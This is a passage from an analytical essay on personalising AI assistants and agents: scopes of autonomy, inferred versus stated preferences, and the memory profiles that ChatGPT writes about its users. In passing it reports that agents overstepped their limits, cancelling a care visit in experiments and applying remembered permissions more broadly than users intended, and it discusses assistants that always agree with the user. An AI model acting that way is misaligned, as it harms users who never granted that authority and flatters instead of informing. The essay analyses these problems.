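Accountability is a more practical concern. If an agent makes a bad payment, the model's developer can blame the operator's settings, the operator can blame the user's preferences, and the user may say they never meant the permission to go that far. *Personalisation within bounds* warns that regulators will find it hard to assess a system that keeps changing and behaves differently for each user. Regulators can test fixed limits more easily because those limits apply to everyone.

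Users may also regret their choices. Kirk and colleagues explicitly don't assume that people would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model gives them. But a developer could justify overriding almost any choice by claiming that the user will regret it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, though, others should warn him and let him decide. An agent that is about to pay an unverified account can nearly always stop and warn the user. Asking first isn't paternalistic in any serious sense, because the user still makes the decision, knowing the risk.

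The hardest case is an adult who understands the consequences and still wants an assistant that always agrees. Even if nobody else would suffer, there is a good reason to refuse, because an assistant that agrees whether the user is right or wrong gives them no evidence that they are right. The user could still enjoy the encouragement, but couldn't use the assistant to check their judgement.

The user might reply that they only wanted encouragement. A developer could reasonably provide it as an explicit role that the user can turn on and off, while keeping the agent's sincere assessments honest. This would work better than applying "always take my side" to every conversation, because the user would know when the agent's agreement was sincere.

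### The same permission in different situations

Rules that sort behaviour by type work poorly for permissions, because the same permission can be harmless for one action and dangerous for another. OpenAI partly solves this by requiring an agreed "scope of autonomy" for tasks with real-world actions. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The Model Spec suggests recording the scope with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and an end time, after which the agent must stop until the user agrees a new scope. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London, and before starting, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

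With this approach, "never ask before acting" could become permission to delete files in one folder until Friday, but not to spend any money. The agent wouldn't need to interrupt the user during the clean-up. The narrower permission also avoids asking for so many trivial confirmations that users start approving everything automatically, a danger OpenAI mentions.

Someone still has to choose the limits, though, and a long form would annoy users as much as repeated questions would. A simple spending cap also misses harmful actions that cost nothing, such as when agents cancelled the care visit in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

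Other permissions depend on circumstances that are hard to put in a form. Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs that they are at risk. This is better than a permission that applies in every conversation, but it relies on the model to detect such signs, and agents often apply remembered permissions more broadly than the user intended. For irreversible actions, the software check that Liang and colleagues proposed is probably safer.

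### When is an inferred preference enough?

Under OpenAI's rules, a user's hints are enough to change an assistant's style but not its honesty. For instance, an assistant asked to talk like a realistic pirate can infer that swearing is fine, but it cannot infer that a user who dislikes criticism wants it to lie.

An inferred preference is evidence of what someone wants, but it doesn't show that they have agreed to anything. If a user always approves an agent's purchases, the agent might correctly predict that they would approve the next one. But the user has not given up the right to say no, and may have been checking each one first. An explicit instruction also makes it clearer who is responsible if something goes wrong. Kirk and colleagues draw a related distinction between systems that involve the user in a conscious choice and those that learn passively from the user's behaviour.

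For many choices, an assistant can infer what the user wants instead of asking. It can shorten its answers after a user has skipped several long ones, for example, because the user will see the change and can easily reverse it. The case for asking is much stronger if the user wouldn't notice the change, as with a missing option in a list of recommendations, or couldn't undo it. But explicit instructions take effort to give, and Kirk and colleagues point out that minority groups may need to adapt the defaults most, and so have to do more of this work.

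A stated preference doesn't always have more authority than an inferred one. If a user said "don't ask me again" about something else, an agent that applies it to a payment is inferring that the user would say the same there, even if its memory contains the user's exact words. Whether a preference counts as stated or inferred therefore depends on the situation as well as the wording.

One rule for remembered preferences could let an agent follow an inferred preference when the effect is visible and easy to reverse. The agent could follow a stated preference in situations similar to those in which the user stated it, and ask before applying it to something with higher stakes. Researchers would need to test whether models can reliably judge which situations are similar.

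### Who writes the profile?

ChatGPT stores most of its memories about users without being asked to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by people who had requested their own data under European privacy law. Of the 80 participants, 65 had at least one entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask the system to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

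The 96% figure for automatic entries may be somewhat too high. Dash and colleagues looked for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they could have missed someone who wrote "from now on, keep it short". But such requests would have to be very common to change the overall finding. The result also may not apply to occasional users, because each participant had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations.

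Automatic entries can be accurate. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But users who mention something haven't necessarily asked the system to remember it. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

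The two studies interpret OpenAI's policy differently. Dash and colleagues consider automatic saving consistent with the policy, because OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But they criticise the gap between that practice and the documentation's emphasis on user involvement. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that the findings contradict OpenAI's statement that users are in control of what ChatGPT remembers. Users do have some control, but mostly after ChatGPT has saved something.

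### What can users fix?

OpenAI has since given users more ways to inspect their profiles. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that "memory sources" show some of the saved memories and past chats used to personalise an answer. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says a later update added a summary page where users can correct what ChatGPT remembers and tell it when to bring up certain topics.

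Inspecting an agent's memories helps users find false or sensitive entries. The 65 people with memories in Dash and colleagues' study had an average of about 32 entries each, which they could read in a few minutes. But reading an entry doesn't show how an agent will use it. A user might see "prefers not to be asked for confirmation" and agree that it is true, without realising that the agent might then make payments without asking. Some systems also store preferences as a list of numbers or in the model's weights, which users can't read.

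Correction works well for a plain mistake, such as the wrong home city. A true statement that is too broad is harder to correct, because the user has to foresee where it could cause trouble. Letting users limit information to certain topics helps in some of these cases, such as keeping health information out of conversations about work, but it helps less with a permission that could affect any topic.

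The system also has to follow the corrected profile. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This is a substantial improvement, but it suggests that editing a preference doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it.

Deleting a memory entry stops the system from using it, but the same information may still be in past chats. If the system can use those chats or save new memories automatically, the preference may come back. Users can avoid this by having a temporary chat, which doesn't use or update memory. Removing a preference from a model's weights is harder, and *Personalisation within bounds* notes that it is unclear how people could enforce a legal right to be forgotten in that case.

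Deletion also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, or changes in the user's own tastes or opinions. It may even remove useful information, because a record of a withdrawn preference, like those in *HabitusMem*, can stop an agent from making the same guess again.

Another option is to keep some information out of the profile from the start. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite a user's messages so that they revealed less about the person. More than 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the system from linking sensitive information to the user, while largely preserving the meaning. But rewriting can remove details that the assistant needs. Someone who leaves a kidney condition out of a question about painkillers may not get the warning that applies to them.
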